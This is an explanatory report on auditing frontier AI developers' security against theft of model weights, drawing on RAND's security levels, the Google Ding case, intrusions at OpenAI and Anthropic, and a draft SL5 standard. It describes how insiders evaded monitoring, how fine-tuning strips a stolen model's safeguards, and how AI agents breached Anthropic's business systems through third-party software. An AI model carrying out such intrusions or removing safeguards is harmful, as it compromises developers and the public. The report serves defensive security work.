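# Security audits of AI developers to prevent the theft of frontier model weights

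## Model weights, theft and what an audit is

A security audit of an AI developer examines how well the company protects its systems and secrets. The auditor compares the company's practices with stated criteria and gives a reasoned opinion. At a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available, the most valuable secret is usually the file of model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. When a user types a question, software turns the words into numbers and combines them with the weights, step by step, to calculate an answer. Anyone with a copy of the file, suitable computers and some skill in machine learning can run the model without the developer.

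### What a thief gains

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training, along with the work of gathering data and improving the training methods, and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together. The architecture is easier to get because it is much less information, more employees know it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

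A developer cannot recover or disable stolen model weights. Most data theft leaves the victim with some remedy, such as cancelling stolen card numbers or changing stolen passwords, but a copy of the weights works exactly as the original does. The developer may not notice the theft, because the original stays where it was. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal from West Point, describes the same problem in models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. A developer can update, restrict or withdraw a model it hosts, and can see who uses it for what, but nobody can recall a file that others have downloaded.

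A thief can also escape the model's safeguards. Some, such as request filters and monitoring for abuse, run on the developer's servers and are not stolen with the weights. Others, such as the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, are trained into the weights, but a thief can weaken or remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that one thief could then supply many users. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that thieves would lack developers' reputational, legal and commercial reasons for releasing a model with care.

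How long a stolen model stays valuable depends on how it is used. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, says that a stolen model's advantage in a race between countries shrinks as newer models appear, though it may still amount to years. For someone who wants to do serious harm, the stolen model is just as useful after the developer releases a better one a few months later.

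Distillation differs from weight theft, although news reports often cover the two together. A company that distils a model sends it many questions and trains a second model on the answers. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities, but the first one's weights never leave the developer's servers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They also acknowledged that the technique is legitimate and useful in AI research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Stolen weights keep the original model's abilities, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI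 secrets* (2026).

RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks because the study covers mimicry as well as copying. An auditor needs to assess the two differently. Distillation happens through the same service that ordinary customers use, and the defences against it are checks on accounts and patterns of use. A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still have much of a model's ability reproduced by others in this way.

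### Who steals, and by what routes

The likely thieves are criminals, competitors, states and insiders. Criminals want money from selling the weights or from extortion. Competitors want to save years of work. States want economic or military advantage, and the strongest can assign dedicated teams to a single target. Insiders are employees, contractors or partners who misuse legitimate access, and they may act alone or for any of the others. RAND instead ranks attackers by resources, in five classes from amateurs to the most capable states.

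The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant one. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example that helps explain why. In it, fifty people can read the full weights, and the company is 98% confident in each of them. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With five such people, it falls to about 10%. The 98% is an assumption, but at any level of confidence below 100%, the chance of a leak rises with the number of people who have access. An auditor will therefore want to know who can read the weights and why each person needs to.

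Hiring, buildings and suppliers are therefore security matters. RAND lists 38 ways to attack a developer to get its weights, and 15 of them fall under human intelligence, physical access or supply chains. They include bribery, extortion, break-ins and sending an agent to apply for a job. Some are cheap. For example, anyone can buy a USB cable for $180 that gives an attacker remote control of any computer it is plugged into.

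An attacker who compromises one supplier can reach thousands of organisations at once. Nevo described an example to Rodriguez and Harris. In an attack that began in 2019, a group thought to work for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in software updates from the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates. The attackers targeted more than 200 of them further, including Microsoft and several US government departments, and went undetected for an estimated 14 months. An audit of any one victim's own staff and offices could have found nothing wrong. Cloud partners raise a similar problem because developers rent much of their computing, so the weights may be stored in a building that another company owns and staffs.

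RAND's interviewees gave fairly similar ratings to ordinary digital attacks, but their ratings of attacks on buildings, suppliers and people varied widely. An auditor should therefore examine operational security directly, rather than assume that good network defences make up for weaknesses in it. The variation in ratings does not show that attacks on buildings, suppliers and people are common.

### The parts of an audit

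*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far it meets a set of criteria. The criteria are requirements, which can come from a published standard, a law, a contract or the company's own policies. A company that writes its own criteria can pass by setting weak requirements.

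The scope of an audit is the sites, systems, staff, activities and suppliers it covers, and the period it covers them for. A favourable opinion on the head office gives little assurance if the weights are used in a data centre outside the scope. Evidence consists of records, statements and other verifiable information. ISO notes that it generally comes from samples, because an auditor has limited time and money. The opinion is the auditor's conclusion after considering all the findings, and a useful one includes the reasons and any reservations.

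A company can assess itself, or a customer or an independent organisation can assess it. The advantage of self-assessment is that the company's own staff know the systems and can see everything. But they may share the same blind spots, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for third-party audits and adds that the auditors need deep access to non-public information. An independent auditor who sees only what the company chooses to publish is credible but has little evidence on which to base an opinion.

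Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body, based on an audit, that an organisation meets a standard. It usually lasts for a fixed period. Outsiders often see only the certificate, which has little room for reservations. A company can also commission an audit without seeking certification.

### Five kinds of evidence

A control is a specific safeguard that an auditor can check to see whether it is in place and working. For example, a developer might require a second person's approval before anyone can read the weights file. The auditor can use five kinds of evidence for this check.

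| Evidence | In this example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The written access policy | Whether the company has a rule and whether the rule makes sense | Whether anyone follows it |
| Interviews | Engineers explain how they get approval | Whether staff know the rule and where it gets in their way | Whether their account is true and complete |
| Inspected configurations | The permission settings on the storage system | Whether the software enforces the rule on the day of inspection | What the settings were last month, or whether another copy of the file exists elsewhere |
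| Sampled records | Log entries for past access, each matched to an approval | Whether the rule worked in the sampled cases | Access outside the sample, or access that never reached the log |
| Simulated attacks | Testers start with a junior engineer's account and try to copy the file | That a route exists, if they succeed | That no route exists, if they fail |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a shorter list of methods in *800-53a*, its guide to assessing security controls: examining, interviewing and testing. NIST (2016) also describes automated checks that compare a system's actual state with the desired one. A developer could run such checks every day, which would help catch changes made after a single inspection.

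Policies and settings are mostly evidence of a control's design, that is, whether it would prevent the harm if it worked as intended. Operating effectiveness is whether the control did work throughout a period. Financial auditors have long distinguished the two. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US organisation for the auditing profession, warns that a sign-off alone is little or no evidence that a review was effective, and that asking management is not enough. The same applies to approvals for access to model weights. A log may show an approval for every access even if a colleague clicked "yes" within two seconds each time. The auditor needs to find out what the approver checked and whether they have ever refused a request.

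Sampling can miss rare cases of unapproved access to the weights. Suppose staff opened the weights file 400 times in a year and the auditor picks 25 of those occasions at random. If eight of the 400 lacked approval, the sample will miss all eight about 59% of the time. If only one lacked approval, the figure rises to about 94%. A financial auditor can often accept this because a single small error rarely changes the overall picture, but a single unapproved copy can be enough to lose the weights. For this control, it would be better for software to match every log entry to an approval, and for auditors to keep sampling for questions that need human judgement.

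Simulated attacks come in two main forms. A penetration test is an authorised search for exploitable weaknesses in a defined set of systems, and it produces a list of things to fix. A red team imitates a particular attacker and pursues a goal, such as reaching the weights. Depending on the agreed rules, its members may phone the help desk or try to walk into the building, and the exercise also tests whether the defenders notice. AI developers often use "red-teaming" to mean searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, a usage that Bengio and colleagues record in their glossary. A company can do a lot of this second kind of red-teaming without testing the security of its weights.

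### What an audit cannot prove

An audit can confirm that the controls within its scope work, but it cannot prove that no route to the weights exists, because nobody has a complete list of routes. RAND assumes that attackers have methods still unknown to security experts. Many of the national security specialists interviewed for its study said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

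Testers also face limits that a state does not. Evaluators often judge a system by estimating what it would cost to break in, for example $500,000 to buy or develop an attack on a web browser. RAND objects that a state may already own the tool and can reuse it for much less. If a red team fails to break in after a few weeks, that shows only that its methods did not work in that time. Even a sound audit opinion goes out of date quickly because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

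Audits can still reduce the risk, because closing the known routes leaves attackers with rarer and more difficult ones. RAND judged eight of its 38 attack methods likely to be infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker, though feasible for at least one of the two stronger classes. An audit opinion that a developer can withstand a criminal gang is therefore a much weaker claim than one that it can withstand a major intelligence service, so readers need to know which attacker the auditor considered.

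Nuclear plants, banks, defence suppliers and the companies that issue web certificates face versions of the same difficulty. Six questions make their arrangements comparable with those for AI developers:

1. Who sets the standard? It may be a regulator, an industry body or the company itself.
2. Which attacker does the standard assume?
3. Who does the testing, and who chooses and pays them?
4. What do they test? They may read policies, check controls in operation or attempt a theft, and they may or may not include suppliers and buildings.
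5. Who sees the result? A detailed report helps customers and regulators to judge a company, but it would also help a thief.
6. What follows a failure? The company may have to make repairs, lose a certificate or stop operating, or it may face no consequence at all.

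## Thefts and intrusions at AI companies

The best documented theft from an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He copied confidential documents for almost a year, and Google discovered the theft roughly 19 months after he began. He took chip and data centre designs rather than model weights, but he got past the kinds of control that also guard weights. His trial made many of the details public.

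### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models, so he had legitimate access to confidential documents about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The department's earlier *Indictment* (2024) put the number of files at more than 500, and prosecutors later raised it to more than 1,000. The Wire China, a business magazine that followed the trial, gives a total of more than 14,000 pages.

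Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents were trade secrets. The documents described the AI chips Google designs, the systems it builds around another company's chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While copying them, Ding accepted a job as chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up, and he later founded his own company in China. He told investors that he could replicate Google's platform. The Wire China notes that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or even opened them after uploading them.

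### Which controls failed

According to the indictment, Google's security controls included guards, cameras, badge-controlled doors, two-factor login, security training, logs of file transfers and software to detect confidential data leaving the network. Google also compared where an employee's badge opened a door with where that employee's account was in use, and it limited network access for staff travelling in China.

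The software for detecting confidential data missed Ding's main series of uploads. He had copied text and screenshots into new documents on his work laptop and uploaded those. Matt Linton, of Google's security team, testified that this removed the author names and folder locations that the software used to flag files. The volume of data also made detection harder, since Google's monitoring recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day and Ding's first batch was 129 files.

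The location check failed in December 2023, when Ding was in China looking for investors. At his request, his intern scanned his badge at the office in California on 4, 6 and 8 December. The Wire China reports that Google had the data to notice that his laptop and badge were on different continents but did not flag the mismatch. The limits on network access from China also failed to stop him from uploading more files from Google's network on 2 December, while he was there.

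Google did detect that upload, which went to a second personal account. Some of the 66 files contained information about employees, and the security team suspected that Ding was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he was not looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Fuller closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads, although the logs recorded them. Fuller testified that Ding did not seem to be in the office during the call. It was one in the morning in China, and the intern scanned Ding's badge in California that same day.

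Three weeks later, an outsider told Google that Ding had presented his company at an investor event in Beijing, and Google suspended his network access within about an hour. Investigators then searched his history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. But his laptop still worked the next morning, and he deleted thousands of files before Google locked it remotely. The FBI recovered copies from his personal account.

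In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of espionage because the evidence did not show that he had meant to benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and he received a sentence of a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October, the Justice Department was appealing the espionage acquittal (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

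Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding used his own laptop and accounts, and he advertised his plans on stage. An insider working for a competent intelligence service would probably have left fewer signs, which is a concern for anyone relying on similar controls.

### What an audit of Google could have found

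An auditor who read Google's policies would probably have given a favourable opinion. Prosecutors listed the same policies in court to show that Google had protected its information, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports Google's statement that it had strict safeguards and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement. Both claims can be true even though Google took 19 months to notice the theft.

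Random samples of the transfer logs would almost certainly have missed it too. If each of the 129 files in the first batch counted as one event among that day's six million, an auditor who picked 25 events at random would have had about a 1 in 1,900 chance of seeing any of them.

A simulated theft would have been much more likely to expose these weaknesses. A tester with an ordinary engineer's account could have tried to move harmless marked documents to a personal account, first unaltered and then altered. If the altered documents had got through, the test would have revealed the weakness in the monitoring software. An auditor could also have arranged for colleagues to scan the badges of some employees known to be travelling, and checked whether the security team received an alert.

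Interviewing junior staff might have helped the auditor. Ding's intern told the court that colleagues often scanned badges for one another after Google required people to return to the office in 2023. A security manager describing the badge system might not have known or mentioned this.

Two other checks would have taken little effort. An auditor could have reopened a sample of closed insider investigations to see how far back each investigator had searched, and counted the accounts able to open each sensitive document. The indictment states that only staff whose work required it could see the trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), the defence claimed that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. The defence had an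 obvious interest in a high number, but an auditor can use permission settings to check who had access without relying on testimony.

All of this is easier to see in hindsight. A tester in 2021 might have tested the software only against copying methods it already recognised, and reported that it worked.

Weights also differ from documents in ways that help the defender. Someone can retype a design document, photograph it or remember the main points, but a thief needs nearly all of a weights file, and the file is large. The largest of Meta's first LLaMA models had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anthropic caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the files are so large, such a cap can slow a thief without recognising what the data is, though it would have done little to stop Ding, who took documents.

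### Intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI because it believed that the hacker was a private individual and that no customer data was involved. The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024, when Cade Metz reported it in the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. The public account does not establish how long the hacker had access before OpenAI noticed.

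An audit limited to the systems that hold the weights would have missed this weakness. The auditor would have needed to search the messaging system for material that could help a thief, such as passwords or descriptions of a model's architecture. A written rule against posting secrets would have been poor evidence that employees didn't post them, since people tend to write informally to colleagues they trust.

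The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The device was plugged into the back of a television, and prosecutors believe it had been there since about 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). OpenAI staff found it about two days later. The complaint alleges that cameras recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to use it, and that on 5 October he went in and appeared to look behind the television. He pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news outlet Ifeng reported in November.

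An OpenAI employee was arrested after a listening device was found in a company conference room, in what officials described as an attempt to capture conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and dismissed the employee, an engineer, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. The company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

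Two days is very quick compared with Google's 19 months, but how reassuring that is to an auditor depends on how the staff found the device. A scheduled search would probably find the next one too, while a lucky discovery might not be repeated. Records of past searches would show which it was. Before the incident, a tester without permission to use the room could have tried to enter it and leave a harmless object behind. A penetration test of the company's network would have produced no evidence about the room.

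In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission since around the day of its announcement, about two weeks earlier. Anthropic had offered the model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The group got in through an outside vendor's systems, and one member worked for a contractor. The incident involved use of the model rather than theft of a copy. Bloomberg's reporting, rather than an alarm at Anthropic, appears to have revealed the access.

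The group never held the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. Even a perfect audit of how the weights were stored would not have prevented the incident. The useful evidence was a list of every account that could send requests to the model, including vendor accounts, checked against the people Anthropic had approved. A contract requiring the vendor to control access would have shown only that the vendor had promised to do so.

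In October 2026, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral announced that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. They said the agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty program. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. eSecurity Planet gives both accounts in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

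Both companies have commercial reasons for their versions, since a security start-up can attract customers by breaching a famous target, and a developer can lose customers over a breach. The 12 hours cover only the time the agents took to get in. An auditor would also want to know whether Anthropic's monitoring raised an alert and, if so, how long the agents had been inside by then.

Cathedral's operation was much like a simulated attack, but without the client's consent, so a simulated attack that included the third-party software could have found the route beforehand. A test of the weights' storage alone would have missed it. Salary records and internal messages could help someone choose which employees to bribe or deceive, but the intrusion is not evidence that a thief could have gone on to reach the weights. An auditor should therefore start some tests from an ordinary business account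 and see how close to the weights those tests get.

### Weights that have leaked

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known. This is limited evidence of good security, because a developer may not notice a theft, or may keep an intrusion to itself, as OpenAI did in 2023. Google might have taken much longer to learn of Ding's uploads if he had not appeared on stage in Beijing.

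Weights have leaked after companies shared them with selected outsiders. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the files for anyone to download, as James Vincent reported in The Verge that March. In January 2024, a Mistral model appeared online under another name. Arthur Mensch, the French company's chief executive, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The copy was a compressed version of an older model and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify where a copy came from.

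In both cases, the weak point was a recipient the developer had chosen to trust, so inspecting Meta's or Mistral's own servers would have revealed little about the risk. An auditor could have asked for a list of everyone who held a copy and for evidence of how each of them protected it. The number of people on LLaMA's list would have been worrying in itself, since Meta had no practical way to check the computers of so many researchers.

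Neither the LLaMA leak nor the Mistral leak is a good guide to how a thief would take a frontier model today, because Meta had always meant to share LLaMA with many researchers and Mistral's model was already old. Developers that keep their best weights to themselves have no outside recipients who could leak them, unless a cloud partner or a customer also holds a copy.

### AI-assisted attacks and the life of an audit finding

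The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

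Attackers who make more attempts are more likely to break in, even if their methods stay the same. Suppose that each attempt to break into a developer's business systems has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, independently of the others. An attacker who can afford 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting in. If attempts become cheaper and the attacker can afford 2,000, the chance rises to about 86%. An auditor testing the developer's defences would record the same result in both cases, because the defences haven't changed.

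Findings that depend on how much work an attack takes will therefore go out of date first. An auditor might accept that a company takes a month to repair a certain kind of flaw, assuming attackers need longer to find and use it. That assumption is hard to defend if agents can get into a company's business systems in half a day. Similarly, a red team's three weeks without success are less reassuring if an attacker's agents can now do as much work over a weekend.

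Other findings should last longer because they depend mainly on what the company does, such as whether a second person must approve access to the weights or whether a vendor's former staff still have working accounts. The agency's remark about good practice also suggests that ordinary controls are still worth checking. However, the agency was describing attacks on organisations in general, and a frontier developer can expect more determined attackers.

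A single expiry date therefore does not suit the whole audit. An auditor could instead state, for each conclusion, how much attacker effort it assumes and which events should prompt a new test. For systems exposed to the internet, such an event might be the release of a model that is much better at finding flaws, even if the developer has changed nothing since the last audit.

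## RAND's security levels and the draft SL5 standard

Auditors can describe how strong an attacker a developer can withstand by using the scale in RAND's 2024 study, which defines five classes of attacker (OC1 to OC5, for operational capacity) and five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A company at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers of class OC3 and below. RAND intended the levels as a shared vocabulary for companies and policymakers and warns that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so using them as audit criteria goes beyond their intended purpose.

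### How RAND built the scale

RAND started from its list of 38 ways to attack a developer, which fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing it, AI-specific attacks, eavesdropping and other ways into protected networks, physical access, supply chains, and human intelligence. RAND listed an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out. It also included a few that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts said had happened in secret.

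It then defined the attackers by the resources behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up study from RAND, use the same five classes:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
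| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spies | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
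| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, so one country can run operations in two of them. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a few top priorities. A claim that a developer is secure against a particular country is therefore incomplete without a statement of how high a priority the weights are for that country.

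RAND next asked its experts how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each attack. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with defences of about SL1. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Bribing or persuading an employee scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

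RAND used these scores to help decide the level at which to introduce each defence. The general rule is that a defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it prevents. For instance, the programme against insiders first appears at SL3, where the score for bribery rises from 1 to 4. The rule leaves some risk, because a score of 1 can still mean a nearly one in five chance of success. If ten OC3 groups each had an independent 10% chance of getting an agent hired, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65%, yet the rule would not require a specific defence until SL4. RAND later adjusted the lists of defences with its experts, and the background checks it put at SL3 would catch some of these agents.

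The scores are expert judgements. The experts gave first estimates, commented on RAND's tentative scores, and then discussed them at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore calls the scores a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. However, RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out several times.

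The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two strongest classes. They largely agreed on the defences for SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5, so a verdict that a company meets SL2 has firmer support than a verdict about SL4. Even for the lower levels, RAND based the defences on published guidance and expert advice, and it reports no trial attacks on systems built to any of the levels.

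### An auditor's checklist

RAND defines each level by an outcome, such as being likely to stop OC3 attackers. Each level also has a benchmark, which lists the measures that experts think a system needs, at a minimum, to achieve that outcome. An auditor can check the measures but cannot observe the outcome directly. RAND suggests using a benchmark to see whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect, since a company may reach the same goal in a slightly different way. Missing many of the measures is therefore good evidence that a company is below a level, but having all of them is weaker evidence that it has reached the level.

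The table below is a checklist based on part of the SL3 and SL4 benchmarks. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also needs everything in the SL3 column. The last column gives examples of how an auditor could test the SL3 measures.

| Area | SL3 | SL4 adds | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and access to weights | A few central stores; no more than 20 people able to copy the weights | Stores physically separate from other systems | Search the network for other copies, and count the accounts with permission to copy |
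| Staff | Background checks for everyone; screening every six months for people with access to weights | A programme like the one for US nuclear weapons staff; occasional integrity tests | Pick people with access at random and ask for their latest screening records |
| Buildings | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route to the servers; regular sweeps for hidden devices | Guarding that no one or two people can get past alone; no phones or laptops near the weights | Hide a harmless device before a scheduled sweep |
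| Hardware and software supply | An inventory of all installed software; suppliers with sensitive access as secure as the company | Only approved applications; audits of the code in hardware | Choose one machine and match every program on it to the inventory |
| Network | Critical updates within two days on staff devices and seven on production systems | Devices with few features for an attacker to exploit | Try to connect a laptop that lacks the latest updates |
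| Monitoring | Automatic alerts, plus human review of a sample of sensitive activity | Logs that the hardware prevents anyone from editing | Make an unusual transfer and time the response |
| Testing | A well-funded outside red team with employee credentials and access to code | Testers with experience of foreign intelligence services; attempts to remove weights from inside the store | Read the testers' contract for limits on what they could try |

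An auditor's opinion should give a security level for each area and an overall level no higher than the lowest. A company with SL4 network security and SL2 physical security should be rated no higher than SL2 overall, rather than averaged to SL3, because a thief who can walk into the server room may not need the network.

RAND also expects companies at SL3 to have two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Testers try each layer separately, and a failure of either counts as a failure of the whole system. The number rises to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. This requirement could be one of the harder ones to audit, because layers that look separate on a diagram may depend on the same administrators or login system.

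### Weight storage from SL2 to SL5

At SL2, the company encrypts weights and keeps them only on servers, not on laptops. Researchers may copy them to other servers if the company either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them. An auditor can check most of this with software that scans the company's machines.

At SL3, researchers can no longer make their own copies. The company stores the weights in a few central locations, on machines that it does not share with other organisations or use for less secure work. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any deliberate full copy, such as one made to set up a new data centre. The auditor can now ask for a complete list of copies and match each one to an approval.

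SL4 requires the weights to be kept in a physically separate store with a few defined connections to the outside, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. A cloud service must give the developer's machines at least a dedicated room, and RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet the requirements. The auditor therefore has to inspect the building, which may belong to a cloud company that has not agreed to an audit.

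Under SL5, developers must keep model weights either on a network with no outside connection or in a tamper-proof device. People may remove information from the network only rarely and after strict review. The device can run the model but has no way to output the weights. RAND expected developers to need such a device for models that serve customers, but in 2024 it knew of none. Until one exists, auditors have no device to inspect, and a company that sells access to its best model over the internet cannot fully meet RAND's benchmark.

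### The draft SL5 standard

In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) begin to turn RAND's highest level into detailed requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, chips and staff vetting.

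The draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues intend it mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a company to get more value from using its models internally than from serving them to customers. Strict isolation would then be more practical, since fewer outsiders would need access to the model.

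The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, meaning that it keeps the catalogue's wording and adds guidance for a particular use. For example, the catalogue requires two people to approve sensitive commands but lets organisations decide which commands are sensitive. The overlay stresses operations on the weights and the keys that protect them, and requires at least one approver of weight operations to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Auditors could take some of their methods from NIST's SP 800-53A, which explains how to assess the catalogue's controls.

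Under the draft, a developer trains and uses its protected models on a network with no outside connections. The network may link several sites, but traffic between them must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The network also contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in the enclaves, and engineers may not write and run code there interactively. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments.

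Each enclave has to fit within one building. A hardware limit on outgoing data is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails, so larger transfers between enclaves have to be made on encrypted physical media. This could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres. The limit relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs the developer needs from them, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that the developer would need other controls if this changed.

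The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). All staff fill in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions after they leave the company. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

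The draft SL5 standard has the company rescreen SenL-5 staff every 13 months, whereas RAND calls for screening every six months from SL3 upwards for anyone with access to the weights. The draft adds intensive monitoring between screenings, which may compensate for the longer gap, but an auditor would need to know which rule applies.

### Who accredits the sites

Thiergart and colleagues took their building rules from the standard for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle highly classified information. The rules cover matters such as soundproofing, alarms and shielding against radio signals. Under the draft, however, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits each site, and the company's own vetting replaces government security clearances.

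This self-assessment weakens the assurance that outsiders can take from an SL5 claim. The security chief may be judging a design they approved themselves, and a refusal could delay an expensive training run. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

An outside auditor could review the security chief's decision, but the draft does not require it. The draft also does not require the company to show the result to anyone outside, and it sets no penalty for failure. RAND and the task force have no authority over developers, so any consequences would have to come from a company's own policy, a contract or a law.

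### What the draft leaves open

Three of the open questions could change the whole design. The first is whether a private company can, without government help, vet staff well enough to stop a major intelligence service. The second is whether software can reliably detect training data and other inputs that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues consider today's methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers, but still require companies to screen all incoming data. The third is whether any encrypted long-distance link is safe from such attackers.

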